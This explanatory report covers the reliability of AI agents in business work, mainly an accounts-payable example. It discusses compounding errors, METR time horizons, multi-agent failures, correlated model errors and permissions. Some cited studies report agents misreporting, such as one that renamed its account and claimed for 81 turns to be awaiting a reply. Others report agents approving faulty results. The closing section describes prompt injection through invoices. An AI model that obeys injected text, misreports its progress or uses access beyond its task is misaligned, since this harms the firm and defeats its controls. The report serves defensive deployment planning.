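Many errors do no lasting damage. The accounts-payable agent might search under a misspelled name, get no results and try again, or make a typo in a memo that the manager still understands. Rahman and colleagues found that agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs in which they made a mistake. If three in ten mistakes were harmless in the example above, the effective failure rate would fall from 1% to 0.7% per step, and success over 100 steps would rise from 37% to about 50%.

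Most mistakes still went uncorrected. In 38.5% of the runs with a mistake, the agent never noticed it. When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught their own mistake in only about one run in seven. Of the failed software and computer-use runs, 84% ended on a step that looked correct, so someone reading only the last step would have seen no sign of trouble.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traces errors through 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together. The original fault came early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the task failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Another AI model did the labelling. The sample contains only failures, so the study can't show how often agents act on such evidence and go on to succeed.

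Wang and colleagues describe a run in which one bad decision used up the rest of the task. The agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The agent needed something to make it stop and check whether its message had reached the right person; a lower error rate in those 81 turns would not have helped.

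### Checks between steps

Suppose a check follows every step, and catches and corrects a share d of the errors. If the agent makes errors at rate e, each step now fails at rate e(1 − d), and a task of n steps succeeds with probability

(1 − e(1 − d))ⁿ

With e at 1% and d at 90%, only 0.1% of steps fail, and success over 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%.

| Share of errors the check corrects | Failure rate per step | Success over 100 steps |
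|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 37% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 61% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 99% |

A check that corrects 90% of errors therefore helps a long task as much as a model that makes a tenth as many errors. But the check has to use information that the error didn't affect. The firm in the example checked for duplicates using the misread number. A search by supplier, date and amount would have found the earlier payment.

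If a single check at the end stops 90% of bad outcomes, then out of 100 tasks, 37 come out right, 57 are stopped and six wrong results get through. With checks after every step, 90 come out right and about ten are wrong. The final check lets through fewer wrong results but leaves 57 tasks to redo, so a firm that handles payments has good reason to use both kinds of check.

Such checks work best in software. If an agent calls a function by the wrong name, the program stops within seconds and shows an error message. Existing tests can also reveal whether a repair broke something else. Rahman and colleagues report that, in their reasoning, software agents missed 76% of their mistakes, yet they solved the task 72% of the time. In computer use, agents usually noticed that something was wrong but solved the task only 19% of the time. The researchers attribute this gap to the feedback the agents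 received. The tasks also differed in other ways that may explain part of the gap, though the agents' harness apparently does not.

Reid and colleagues likewise treat software engineering as an exception, because a program can verify the output and errors show up quickly. They contrast it with law, where a qualified practitioner has to assess the work, and with long-range planning, where nothing can confirm that a plan was the best one. *ASIWorld* (2026), a test in a simulated survival world, found a similar difference. Most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors, but they tended to skip preparation and forget details when no error message prompted them.

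Invoice work contains both kinds of error. Software can catch a total that doesn't add up, or a price that differs from the purchase order, before payment. But a delivery charged to the wrong department may go unnoticed until the year-end audit. The formula for checks still applies, but d is close to zero until the audit, and by then the agent may have repeated the error hundreds of times.

Asking the agent to check its own work is a weak substitute. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, reports that self-correction without outside feedback does not reliably improve a model's reasoning and can make it worse. A separate model is not always much better. The best of the six leading models that Rahman and colleagues tested as judges found the first mistake in 27% of software runs and 32% of computer-use runs. A much smaller model that they trained for the purpose did better.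 When it chose among several attempts by the same agent, success on the command-line tasks rose from 82% to 90%. A firm could use this method to choose among draft memos, but not for payments, because each attempt would move real money.

Catching an error is also easier than undoing it. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs. In most of the others, the agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again. They also warn that a restored agent may repeat completed actions, including payments.

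### METR's time horizons

Counting steps is a poor way to compare tasks, because a step can be a mouse click or a page of code. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. METR pays professionals to attempt over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and runs each agent six times on each task, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It then fits a curve of the agent's success rate against the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts 80%. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for two hours.

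GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, according to METR's evaluation as cited by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 at about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives that last figure a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which is wide because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that its task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

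*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes new measurements that METR published on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at work that called for judgment. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI models, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful.

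### Ord's half-life model

A 50% success rate is far too low for most unattended work, so a deployer needs to know how much shorter a task must be before the agent almost always succeeds. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple answer. In this model the agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time that the task contains. Statisticians call this a constant hazard rate. It makes the 50% horizon a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance, and an agent with a 50% horizon of T₅₀ completes a task of length t with probability

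0.5^(t/T₅₀)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. If an agent has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. This is the pⁿ formula again, with each step being one minute of the time a human would take to do the task. For an agent with a 16-hour half-life, the chance of failure is about 0.07% per minute.

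The horizon for another success rate s is T₅₀ multiplied by ln(s)/ln(0.5). For 99%, the multiplier is about 1/69, so a T₅₀ of 16 hours gives a horizon of about 14 minutes.

| Success rate required | Share of the 50% horizon | Task length, if the 50% horizon is 16 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.32 | about 5 hours |
| 90% | 0.15 | about 2 hours 25 minutes |
| 99% | 1/69 | about 14 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1/693 | under a minute and a half |

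Ord judged that the half-life model fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve, which has an extra parameter, but he did not run a formal comparison. A simple test is to compare the 80% and 50% horizons. The model puts the 80% horizon at 0.32 of the 50% horizon, but METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found it was four to six times shorter, or 0.17 to 0.25 of the 50% horizon. For GPT-5, the model predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but the measured figure was 25. The model therefore seems to overestimate the length of tasks that agents can complete at higher success rates.

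The gap matters more at 99%. If a curve of METR's type is fitted to both of GPT-5's horizons and extended, the 99% horizon is about 1/280 of the 50% horizon. For the 16-hour agent, that is three and a half minutes instead of 14. Neither number was measured. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. For tasks this short, the time a person needs is also a poor guide to difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for them than two-minute tasks.

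Ord has since given up the assumption of a constant rate. Zhao quotes Ord as concluding in 2026 that an agent's hazard rate probably falls as a task goes on, after another researcher's curves fitted the data better. Zhao replies that METR's data can't show this, because they mix easy and hard tasks. If half of all tasks carried a 0.1% risk of failure per minute and the other half carried 5%, an agent would complete 94% of the easy tasks and 5% of the hard ones at one hour, or about 49% overall. At two hours it would complete 89% of the easy tasks and almost none of the hard ones, or 44% overall. If every task had the same constant rate, 49% at one hour would imply only 24% at two. The overall risk per minute would therefore appear to fall with task length, even though it stayed constant within each task. Ord's original paper had raised this possibility in a footnote.

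In METR's tests on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A firm whose work resembled the first third could leave the agent alone for much longer than 14 minutes at a time. To find out whether its work does, the firm would have to run the agent repeatedly on its own tasks, which it needs to do anyway to measure consistency.

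### How long an agent can work alone

The acceptable length of a task depends on how much harm a failure would do and how soon a person or an automated check would catch it. An agent with a 16-hour horizon could reasonably spend a night repairing code in an isolated copy of a program, even with a 50% chance of failure, if the firm runs good tests in the morning before keeping the result. An agent that pays suppliers should do only minutes' worth of human work between effective checks if the firm wants 99% of tasks to go right. Even that estimate assumes that METR's tasks are a fair guide to accounts work.

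METR's time horizons are probably too generous a guide. METR describes its tasks as much cleaner than most paid work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with what OpenAI and Google reported about their own internal work, and found the extrapolations 33 and 41 times too long. Part of that gap may come from the extrapolation, since Naam estimated the horizons from other test scores. Even so, a gap this large is a good reason to start with short intervals.

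Processing 2,000 invoices in a day counts as 2,000 short tasks rather than one long one. Each invoice may take a clerk only a few minutes, and a mistake on one need not affect the next. METR likewise counts solving 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Errors build up when the agent carries something forward, such as a supplier's new bank details or a note that a supplier quotes prices before tax. If the note is wrong, every later invoice from that supplier will be wrong too. The firm can limit this by starting each invoice afresh and checking any change to a shared record before the agent uses it again.

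The safe interval should grow quickly if current trends hold. METR's original paper found that both the 50% and the 80% horizon had doubled about every seven months, and Newsroom America puts the doubling time at four months. The doubling time is better established than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied how METR handles human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while a plausible systematic error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

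Under Ord's model, an agent would need a 50% horizon of about 550 hours to complete an eight-hour task with 99% success. Reaching that horizon from 16 hours would take just over five doublings, or between 20 months and three years at those two rates. The estimate applies to work that software can check. For work that depends on judgment, or where errors take weeks to appear, METR's November results suggest slower progress, and a deployer would need its own evidence before leaving an agent alone for longer.

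## How errors spread among many agents

A firm can expand its digital workforce by building a team of agents that each do part of one task, or by running many copies of one agent, each processing its own invoices. In a team, a mistake can pass from one agent to the next, just as a misread digit carries through the later steps of a single agent's task. Copies pass nothing to one another, but they share a model and instructions, so one flaw can make them all fail on the same day. In both cases, one firm controls all the agents. Reid and colleagues treat agents from different organisations separately because no single firm can set the rules for all of them.

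### When a team does better than one agent

The invoice job could go to a team, with one agent to read the invoice, another to find the purchase order, a third to look for signs of fraud and a fourth to coordinate them and write the memo. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested when such teams outperform a single agent. The researchers, from Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared five designs:

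- single, where one agent does the whole task
- independent, where several agents work separately and the system joins their outputs together
- centralised, where a coordinating agent, or orchestrator, hands out the work and reviews the results
- decentralised, where the agents discuss the task in rounds until they agree
- hybrid, where an orchestrator is in charge but the agents also exchange some messages directly.

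They ran these designs with nine models on six benchmarks, which made 260 combinations because one model was no longer available for the last two benchmarks. Each design had the same computing budget, so a team could not do better just by using more computing. The table gives results for five of the benchmarks, with changes relative to the single agent's success rate.

| Type of work | Single agent's success rate | Change with a team, worst to best design |
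|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% to +9.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% to +5.6% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −14.9% to −2.1% |
| Sequential planning | 56.8% | −70% to −39.1% |

A centralised team raised the success rate in financial analysis from 34.9% to 63.1%, while independent agents lowered the success rate in planning from 56.8% to 17.0%. On average across all the benchmarks and team designs, using a team made almost no difference.

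Financial questions are easy to divide among several agents. One agent could read company filings while another followed regulatory news and a third assessed the effect on operations, and the orchestrator then combined their findings. The planning tasks, set in Minecraft, were poorly suited to this approach. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted it. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, though the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. The team then used much of its budget on messages. Processing one invoice is more like making the wall, because each step needs the result of the one before. A quarterly review of spending across suppliers would be easier to divide.

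Teams also seemed to help less where a single agent already did well. Kim and colleagues put the dividing line at a single-agent success rate of about 45% and call this their most robust finding, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. In their statistical model, the term linking the benefit of extra agents to the single agent's score was not significant in the strictest checks, and on office tasks a decentralised team did slightly better than a single agent that scored 62.9%. Still, an agent that already handles 95% of invoices correctly has little room to improve, and a team would add failures of its own.

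Theorists disagree about teams too, and *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) sets out both sides. Some argue that a single agent uses information better than a team with the same budget, since a summary passed between agents can lose details but can't add any. Others have proved, under different assumptions, that a team's advantage grows with the length of the task. One group also completed a million-step task without an error by splitting it into single steps. Both sides may be right about different kinds of work, since handing over a task does little harm if a short message can contain everything the next agent needs.

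### The seventeenfold figure

Kim and colleagues estimated that independent agents amplify errors 17.2-fold, while a centralised team limits this to 4.4-fold. These much-quoted figures measure the extra work that coordination failures create, not the number of failed tasks. The researchers derived them from execution traces, the logs of what the agents wrote and did. The number of failed tasks rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3. Single agents failed 53% of tasks on average, and independent agents failed 63%.

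The 17.2 also comes from a design with no cross-checking. The system joined the independent agents' outputs without comparing them or taking a vote, because the researchers wanted to isolate the effect of working in parallel. An invoice team built this way would put three readings of the same invoice into the memo, including any wrong ones. Centralised teams, where an orchestrator reviewed the work, made fewer errors of several kinds. For example, they left out facts they had established earlier at a rate of 8.3%, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents.

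It is also unclear whether error amplification explains why some teams did worse. Amplification had no significant effect of its own once the researchers accounted for other features of a team, such as how efficiently it worked. But their statistical model could hardly have isolated one, because each design has a single amplification figure for all six benchmarks.

The full model explained about 37% of the variation in success on combinations held back from the fitting, or 41% with a better measure of each AI model's ability. A simpler version that used only general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36%, so the detailed measures of coordination added little. In *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, a summary for Google of an earlier version of the paper with 180 combinations, Kim and Liu (2026) report that the model identifies the best design for 87%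 of unseen tasks. In the paper, the 87% refers only to new combinations on familiar benchmarks, and the researchers had much more trouble predicting success rates on a kind of work the model had not seen.

The newest AI models in the study were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025. The token budget was small, averaging 4,800 tokens (word fragments) per attempt, or roughly 3,600 words for the whole team. Current models with larger token budgets might coordinate much better. The study is still a reason to test a single agent first, but deployers shouldn't expect its percentages to hold for a new team.

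### How teams fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) classifies failures in 1,642 traces from seven frameworks for building agent teams. The teams failed on between 41% and 86.7% of tasks, depending on the framework. The paper's taxonomy, MAST, has 14 failure modes in three groups. Some come from the design of the system, such as when an agent disregards its instructions. Others arise between agents, such as when one ignores another's input, withholds information or goes ahead without asking about something unclear. The rest are failures of verification, such as stopping too early or approving a wrong result. In the invoice team, the coordinating agent might leave the fraud agent's warning out of the memo, or accept a match because the amounts agree, without checking the supplier.

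Failures between agents made up about a third of the total. Some teams had an agent to verify the result, but its checks were often superficial, such as confirming that a program compiled but not that it worked. Redesigning the teams raised success by 9.4% in one case and 15.6% in another. Cemri and colleagues conclude that better models alone won't be enough, because even capable people fail in a badly structured organisation. The models they tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old, so the failure rates are a poor guide to current teams.

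The categories have held up better than the rates. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied them to newer models and found that approving a faulty result most distinguished failed runs from successful ones. With Gemini 3 Flash, this happened in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. In *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), agents repairing software often ignored advice from a stronger model when the system, rather than the agent, decided when to ask for it. A second opinion is therefore of limited use unless something makes the first agent respond to it.

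A manager may also see no sign that anything went wrong. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that faulty runs by teams of agents often finish without an error message. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two such cases from a forecasting experiment. In one, the agents criticised one another's forecasts until a correct minority view disappeared. In the other, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. Both final forecasts were less trustworthy than a reader would expect from the number of agents involved.

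### Whether stronger agents defer more

*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, a position paper by Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), argues that stronger models catch fewer of one another's mistakes. In the paper's experiment, four agents acting as a consumer advocate, data scientist, regulator and risk manager judged 5,760 invented loan applications in turn, each seeing the opinions of those before it. With a small model, the agents agreed about 90% of the time and corrected about 20% of errors. With models more than twenty times larger, they agreed over 99.9% of the time and corrected less than 0.1% of errors. The paper attributes this to larger models writing more persuasive reasons, which lead later agents to defer to the first.

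However, capable agents that see the same application may reach the same decision independently, so high agreement doesn't by itself show deference. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to compare the decisions each agent makes when it can and can't see the earlier opinions.

The paper's results on ordering also fit poorly with its claim that scale makes these problems worse. Changing the order in which the small model's agents spoke moved the approval rate between 36% and 95%. For the two larger models the range was about 71% to 93%, so order mattered much less. When the agents worked separately and a large model combined their opinions, the approval rate rose with credit score, as it should, from 75% to 90%. The results cover only three open models from 2024 and use synthetic applications. They show that order can matter a great deal, but they don't establish that stronger models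 are generally more deferential.

The invoice team can easily guard against deference by having the fraud agent examine the invoice and record its verdict before it sees the matching agent's conclusion. The firm can then count how often the fraud agent changes its verdict after seeing that conclusion.

### Many copies of one agent

Most invoice work needs copies of an agent more than teams of agents, because each invoice is a separate task. Suppose the copies process 1,000 invoices a day and get 1% of them wrong on average. If the errors are independent, the firm can expect about ten a day, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of about three. A day with more than 20 errors would be very rare.

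Now suppose that all the copies share one flaw, which a new invoice layout or a faulty update sets off on one day in a hundred. In this extreme case of a common-mode failure, they get all 1,000 invoices wrong on that day and make no mistakes on the other 99. The average is still ten errors a day, but the standard deviation is almost 100.

Real workforces fall somewhere in between. Let n be the number of invoices, p the chance of an error on each, and r the correlation between errors on any two invoices, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that both invoices are wrong or neither is. The average number of errors is np whatever the correlation. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is

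np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r]

Each invoice contributes p(1 − p) to the variance, and its correlation with the other n − 1 invoices multiplies that contribution by the term in brackets. Because n − 1 is large, even a small correlation has a large effect on the variance.

| Correlation between errors (r) | Average errors per day | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 32 |
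| 1 | 10 | nearly 100 |

Handling more invoices does not average these swings away when errors are correlated. With 10,000 invoices a day, the firm expects 100 errors. The standard deviation falls from about a third of the average to a tenth if errors are independent, but stays at about three times the average if their correlation, r, is 0.1. A larger workforce with correlated errors therefore makes more errors on its bad days, and the firm must be able to survive those days.

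Human errors are correlated too, since clerks may follow the same misleading manual or mistaken manager, though probably less than the errors of identical copies of an agent. Consistency makes the number of errors vary more from day to day. The steady agent in the earlier example fails on every foreign-currency invoice, so it makes many errors on days when many of them arrive, while the erratic agent's errors are spread more evenly.

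Common-mode failures are also easy to miss in a trial. In the extreme case above, a 60-day trial has a 55% chance of showing no errors. A test on 300 invoices from one week has the same weakness, so the firm should draw its sample from many weeks, suppliers and formats. Once the agents are working, the firm can estimate r by comparing the daily error counts with the formula. If the average is ten errors a day and the standard deviation is 32, r is about 0.1, although the record may still not include a failure that occurs once a year.

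### Different models make similar mistakes

Using models from different companies helps a firm avoid common-mode failures only to the extent that the models fail in different cases, and several studies have found that they often fail in the same ones.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A firm that picks the best model from each of two vendors may therefore get less variety than it expects.

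In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote.

Some of this agreement may come from bad questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. In one case, they all chose the same answer, which was marked wrong because of an error in the test. Studies that use a faulty answer key will overstate how often models err together. But flawed questions are very unlikely to explain all of the agreement.

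Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often models err on the same items, whether or not their wrong answers match. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. Kohli converted this into a number of effective votes, which is the number of independent judges that would carry as much information as the panel:

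n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

The bracket is the same as in the variance formula, but r is now the correlation between two models on one item, not between two invoices. The nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and at this correlation a panel of any size would be worth at most 2.6. The panel was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% if its members had erred independently. Models from the same developer were only slightly more correlated than models from different developers, and the most correlated pair was a Claude model and a Gemini model.

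Panels of people were worth between four and six votes on these tests. This comparison favours people, because a majority of 100 human annotators defined the right answers. Many of the sentences were also ambiguous, so some of the models' "errors" were arguably reasonable readings. But the correlation was slightly higher, at 0.44, on a separate test with fixed answers. The models in the study, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer current, and none of these tests involved invoices, so a deployer would have to measure the correlation on its own work.

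### Agents that check agents

*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes to make systems reliable through redundancy and consensus among agents instead of by improving each one. This can substantially reduce errors if the agents err independently. Suppose three agents each have a 10% chance of misjudging an invoice and the firm follows the majority. The probability that exactly two are wrong is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9, and the probability that all three are wrong is 0.1³, so the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If all three always make the same errors, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time.

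A simple model covers the cases in between. With probability r the agents all succeed or fail together, and otherwise they err independently.

| Correlation between agents' errors (r) | Error rate with three voters | Error rate with nine voters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 0.09% |
| 0.1 | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| 0.4 | 5.7% | 4.1% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

At a correlation of 0.4, close to what Kohli measured, adding six agents reduces the error rate only from 5.7% to 4.1%. No number of agents can reduce it below 4%, which is the correlation times the error rate of one agent. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* calls such a limit a shared-failure floor. Voting removes much of the random error from an agent's inconsistency, but not the errors that all the voters share.

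The same problem affects a single checker. If a second agent also has a 10% error rate, and its errors are independent of the first agent's, it is wrong on 10% of the invoices that the first got wrong. With a correlation of 0.4, it is wrong on 46% of them, so the share of errors that the check can catch falls from 90% to 54%. Kim, Garg and colleagues observed this effect when they used one model to mark others. The marker overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those made by the same company, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given itself.

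A firm can catch more errors by having the second agent process the invoice separately and then comparing the two results. Even when both agents are wrong, their answers may differ, which alerts someone to the problem. If wrong agents give the same wrong answer 60% of the time, as on the first leaderboard, about 28% of the first agent's errors would go unnoticed instead of 46%. This is a rough illustration because it combines figures from different tests.

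Disagreement also helps decide which decisions people should review. In Kohli's main test, the panel was right 90.9% of the time when it was unanimous and 63.1% when it was not. The firm could send split decisions to a clerk, but it should not treat unanimous ones as safe, because they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. If the errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 0.02%.

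A check that fails for different reasons than the agents do is usually more useful than another agent's vote. A rule that blocks a payment above the purchase order's total doesn't depend on how any model reads an invoice, provided the total and the payment amount come straight from the firm's systems. A phone call to a supplier about new bank details is also independent of the agents if the clerk uses a number already on file rather than the one on the invoice.

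### Fixing every copy at once

Because copies are alike, a firm can also correct them all at once. If twenty clerks misunderstand a new tax rule, the firm has to retrain each of them, and some may repeat the mistake. With agents, it can change one instruction, and every copy will receive it with the next invoice. The firm can then use the agents' logs to find invoices that the flaw may have affected and process them again.

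Shared flaws can be easier to notice, too. Hundreds of wrong invoices in one morning will probably prompt an investigation, while ten unrelated errors a day may continue for years. Over time, a workforce with a few shared flaws that the firm finds and fixes could do less harm than one whose members each have different flaws that the firm never finds.

This advantage depends on how soon the firm finds the flaw. Suppose a flaw affects 50 of the 1,000 invoices each day. The firm has 50 invoices to correct if an automatic comparison with purchase orders reveals the flaw on the first day, but 1,000 if it finds the flaw only in a monthly reconciliation, after 20 working days.

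A correction can also cause a new common-mode failure, because it reaches every copy as quickly as the old flaw did. An instruction to add tax to one supplier's prices might lead the agents to add it to other suppliers' prices. The firm can limit this risk by giving the new instruction to a few copies first and comparing their results with those of the other copies. During this trial, a clerk can handle the invoices that the old flaw affects.

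## Permissions and separation of duties

Besides hiring careful clerks and checking their work, firms limit how much damage any one clerk can do. Each clerk has a personal login, so the firm can tell who made an entry and can close the account when that person leaves. The login opens only the systems the clerk's current work requires, a rule known as least privilege. Spending limits cap what the clerk may approve. Separation of duties splits a risky action so that nobody can both start and complete it. For example, the clerk who adds a supplier to the firm's records can't also approve payments to that supplier, so a clerk who invents a supplier needs an accomplice to collect any money. A second person must first approve any action the firm can't reverse, such as a large transfer or the destruction of records.

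These controls don't depend on the worker's motives. An agent doesn't fear dismissal, but a payment system that rejects orders above $1,000 will reject them whether they come from an agent or a clerk. Permissions should therefore carry over to agents better than deterrence does, provided the firm enforces them in its systems and doesn't just describe them in the agent's instructions.

### What the invoice agent may do

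The accounts-payable agent needs its own login, as BNY's agents have. Otherwise the firm can't tell the agent's entries from those of its staff, or set different limits for the agent and the staff. Reasonable permissions for that login might look like this.

| System | What the agent may do alone | What needs a second party |
|---|---|---|
| Shared inbox | Read invoices, ask for a missing document | Delete a message or file |
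| Purchase orders and deliveries | Read them | Change a price or quantity |
| Supplier records | Read names and payment terms | Add a supplier, change bank details |
| Payments | Schedule a routine invoice for the next run | Release the run |
| The agent's own permissions | Nothing | Any change |

The agent has no access to payroll or other people's mail. Limiting what it can read matters because it also writes to suppliers and might put something confidential in a message. The limit in the last row protects the others, since an agent that could issue itself a new login could get around them all.

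The second party can be a manager, a fixed rule or, for low-stakes steps, another agent, but it must hold an approval right that the first agent can't use. If two agents share a login, the payment system can't tell them apart, and one of them can complete the whole action. Separate logins add little if a coordinating agent directs both. Separation of duties is also weaker between agents than between people, because a dishonest clerk has to ask a colleague who might report it, and no comparable risk deters an agent from asking another agent.

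Withdrawing the agent's access takes more steps than closing a clerk's account and collecting a pass. The firm has to cancel the agent's login, stop every running copy and review the payments that the agent has scheduled but nobody has released. It also has to find any spare credentials (passwords or their software equivalents) left in files.

Permissions become harder to set as an agent takes on more kinds of work. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) reports an example from James Cook of IBM. An employee asks a human-resources agent about parental leave, and the agent explains the policy, calculates eligibility, suggests a plan and starts the request. If one login covers all four steps, the agent can misread the policy and file a request based on that mistake without anyone else being involved. The firm could instead let the agent read what it needs for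 the first three steps and require the employee to submit the request.

### Where agents make limits stronger

An employee's spending limit is often just a policy, which the employee can exceed and explain afterwards. For an agent, software can enforce the limit on every payment, with rules more detailed than a person would tolerate. For example, a firm might allow a payment only if it matches an open order, goes to a supplier the firm has paid before and is no more than 2% above the usual amount.

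The firm's software could issue an agent a credential that works for a single invoice and expires after ten minutes, so anyone who finds it later can't use it. No clerk would tolerate 2,000 passwords a day, but an agent's harness can request credentials automatically. Railway, a company that hosts other firms' software and databases, offers agents a similar kind of connection. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog, that the user signs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent may reach, and that the credentials are short-lived and don't stay on the user's disk.

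The firm could also test each new instruction to the agent on a copy of its purchasing and payment systems that has no connection to the bank, before the agent follows it on the live systems. Software developers usually test changes this way, using a copy that no customer uses, called a staging environment.

Finally, a firm can make many of an agent's actions reversible. When an agent deletes a record, the system can hide it for two days before destroying it. Payments are harder to reverse, so the firm can delay them instead. For example, it could hold the first payment to any new bank account for 48 hours while a clerk confirms the details.

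### Where agents make limits weaker

The quickest way to put an agent to work is to let it use somebody's existing login, but this gives the agent all of that person's access, including access it doesn't need. An accounts-payable agent using the finance manager's login can draft a memo recommending a payment and then approve the payment itself. The payment system will show a manager's approval, even though the same agent did both steps and the firm's rules on separation of duties haven't changed. Disabling the login would also lock out the manager, so the firm may hesitate to do it in an emergency.

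Firms also grant broad access for convenience. An agent stops whenever a system refuses a request, and after repeated refusals the person handling them may decide to allow everything. Employees collect unnecessary permissions too, but often do no harm with them, because a clerk who has no work in the payroll system rarely opens it. An agent looks for ways to finish its task and may try any access it finds, so unnecessary permissions are more dangerous with agents than with employees.

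A limit on each action gives less protection when the actions come faster. Suppose a firm allows payments of up to $1,000 without a signature. A clerk who takes three minutes over each invoice could misdirect at most $20,000 in an hour, while an agent that releases one payment a second could misdirect $3.6 million.

A firm can limit its losses by capping the total an agent pays out each day, but caps on particular kinds of payment work better than one overall cap. An overall cap has to leave room for an ordinary day's payments. If the firm pays 2,000 invoices a day at an average of $300, any cap below $600,000 would stop legitimate payments. Payments to new suppliers might total only a few thousand dollars a day, so the firm could cap those at $5,000. It could then lose no more than $5,000 a day to an invented supplier, however fast the agent worked.

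### Instructions hidden in documents

Fraudsters have long sent clerks letters that seem to come from a supplier or a director and ask for payment to a new account. Prompt injection is the equivalent deception for an agent. An attacker puts text in a document, web page or message that the agent will read, worded so that the model treats it as an instruction. For example, an invoice might include an instruction to mark it as already approved.

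A clerk may fall for a convincing forgery, but knows that a supplier's invoice has no authority over the company's staff. A language model has no such clear boundary, because it receives both the company's instructions and the invoice as text and has to infer from the wording and context which text to follow. Developers train models to ignore instructions in the material they process, but a deployer can't count on this working every time.

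Other differences favour the attacker. A message that deceives one copy of an agent will probably deceive the other copies. A clerk who receives five odd letters from the same sender becomes suspicious. Starting an agent afresh for each invoice is a good way to stop old errors from spreading, but the agent then has no memory of earlier messages from the same sender, so the firm needs separate software to count them.

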